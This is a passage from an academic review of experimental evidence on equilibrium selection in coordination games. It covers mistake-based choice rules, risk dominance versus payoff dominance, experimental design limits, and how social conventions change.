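The two rules make different predictions only in the third game, where play settled at all-a, as uniform mistakes predict. But uniform mistakes fit the individual choices badly, and there is a simpler explanation. In that game, one B player who leaves the split state loses about 1 point and is enough to take everyone to all-a, while getting from the split state to all-b takes seven departures. Under either rule, a population that passes through the split state will probably reach all-a first, and 200 rounds may be too few to leave it.

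The waits can be far longer in games without an intermediate resting place. Suppose 20 people played the running example, all revising every round and making uniform mistakes at Lim and Neary's average rate of 7.6 percent. All-1 would last about 16,000 rounds on average, or 80 of Lim and Neary's sessions.

Experiments on risk dominance give mixed results. Lim and Neary cite a 1990 study by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which groups above a certain size consistently ended up at the inferior, risk-dominant equilibrium. All the standard models predict this, so it doesn't show which one is right. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (2012), Frey, Corten and Buskens found instead that experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium (all-1 in the running example), even though it was risk-dominated. Players' reactions to departures also gave the experimenters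 reason to doubt that noise favours risk dominance.

The high shares of best replies partly reflect how the experimenters set up the games. Mäs and Helbing withheld the information that players would need to imitate successful others or plan ahead. Lim and Neary showed only the last round and allowed ten seconds for most choices, which they say may have pushed players towards best replies. They also paid for only two of the 200 rounds, so a departure that lost 33 points cost a player about four US cents on average. People may protest less readily when their income depends on their choices.

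Bergin and Lipman's objection concerns how fast departure rates at different equilibria shrink as noise falls, so rates measured at a single noise level cannot answer it. An experiment could address it by changing the noise level, perhaps by varying the range of payoffs as Frydman and Nunnari did, and comparing how fast departures fall at each equilibrium.

To distinguish between choice rules, field evidence would have to show who departs first from a convention, because every rule predicts that a convention can last a long time. Naidu and colleagues suggest that customary crop shares and employers' recognition of unions changed through departures by people who stood to gain, but they give no data on who departed. Who departs first matters in practice because policy-makers increasingly try to change social norms, for example to end female genital mutilation, and they rely partly on this theory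 (Nax, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021, *What noise matters?*).
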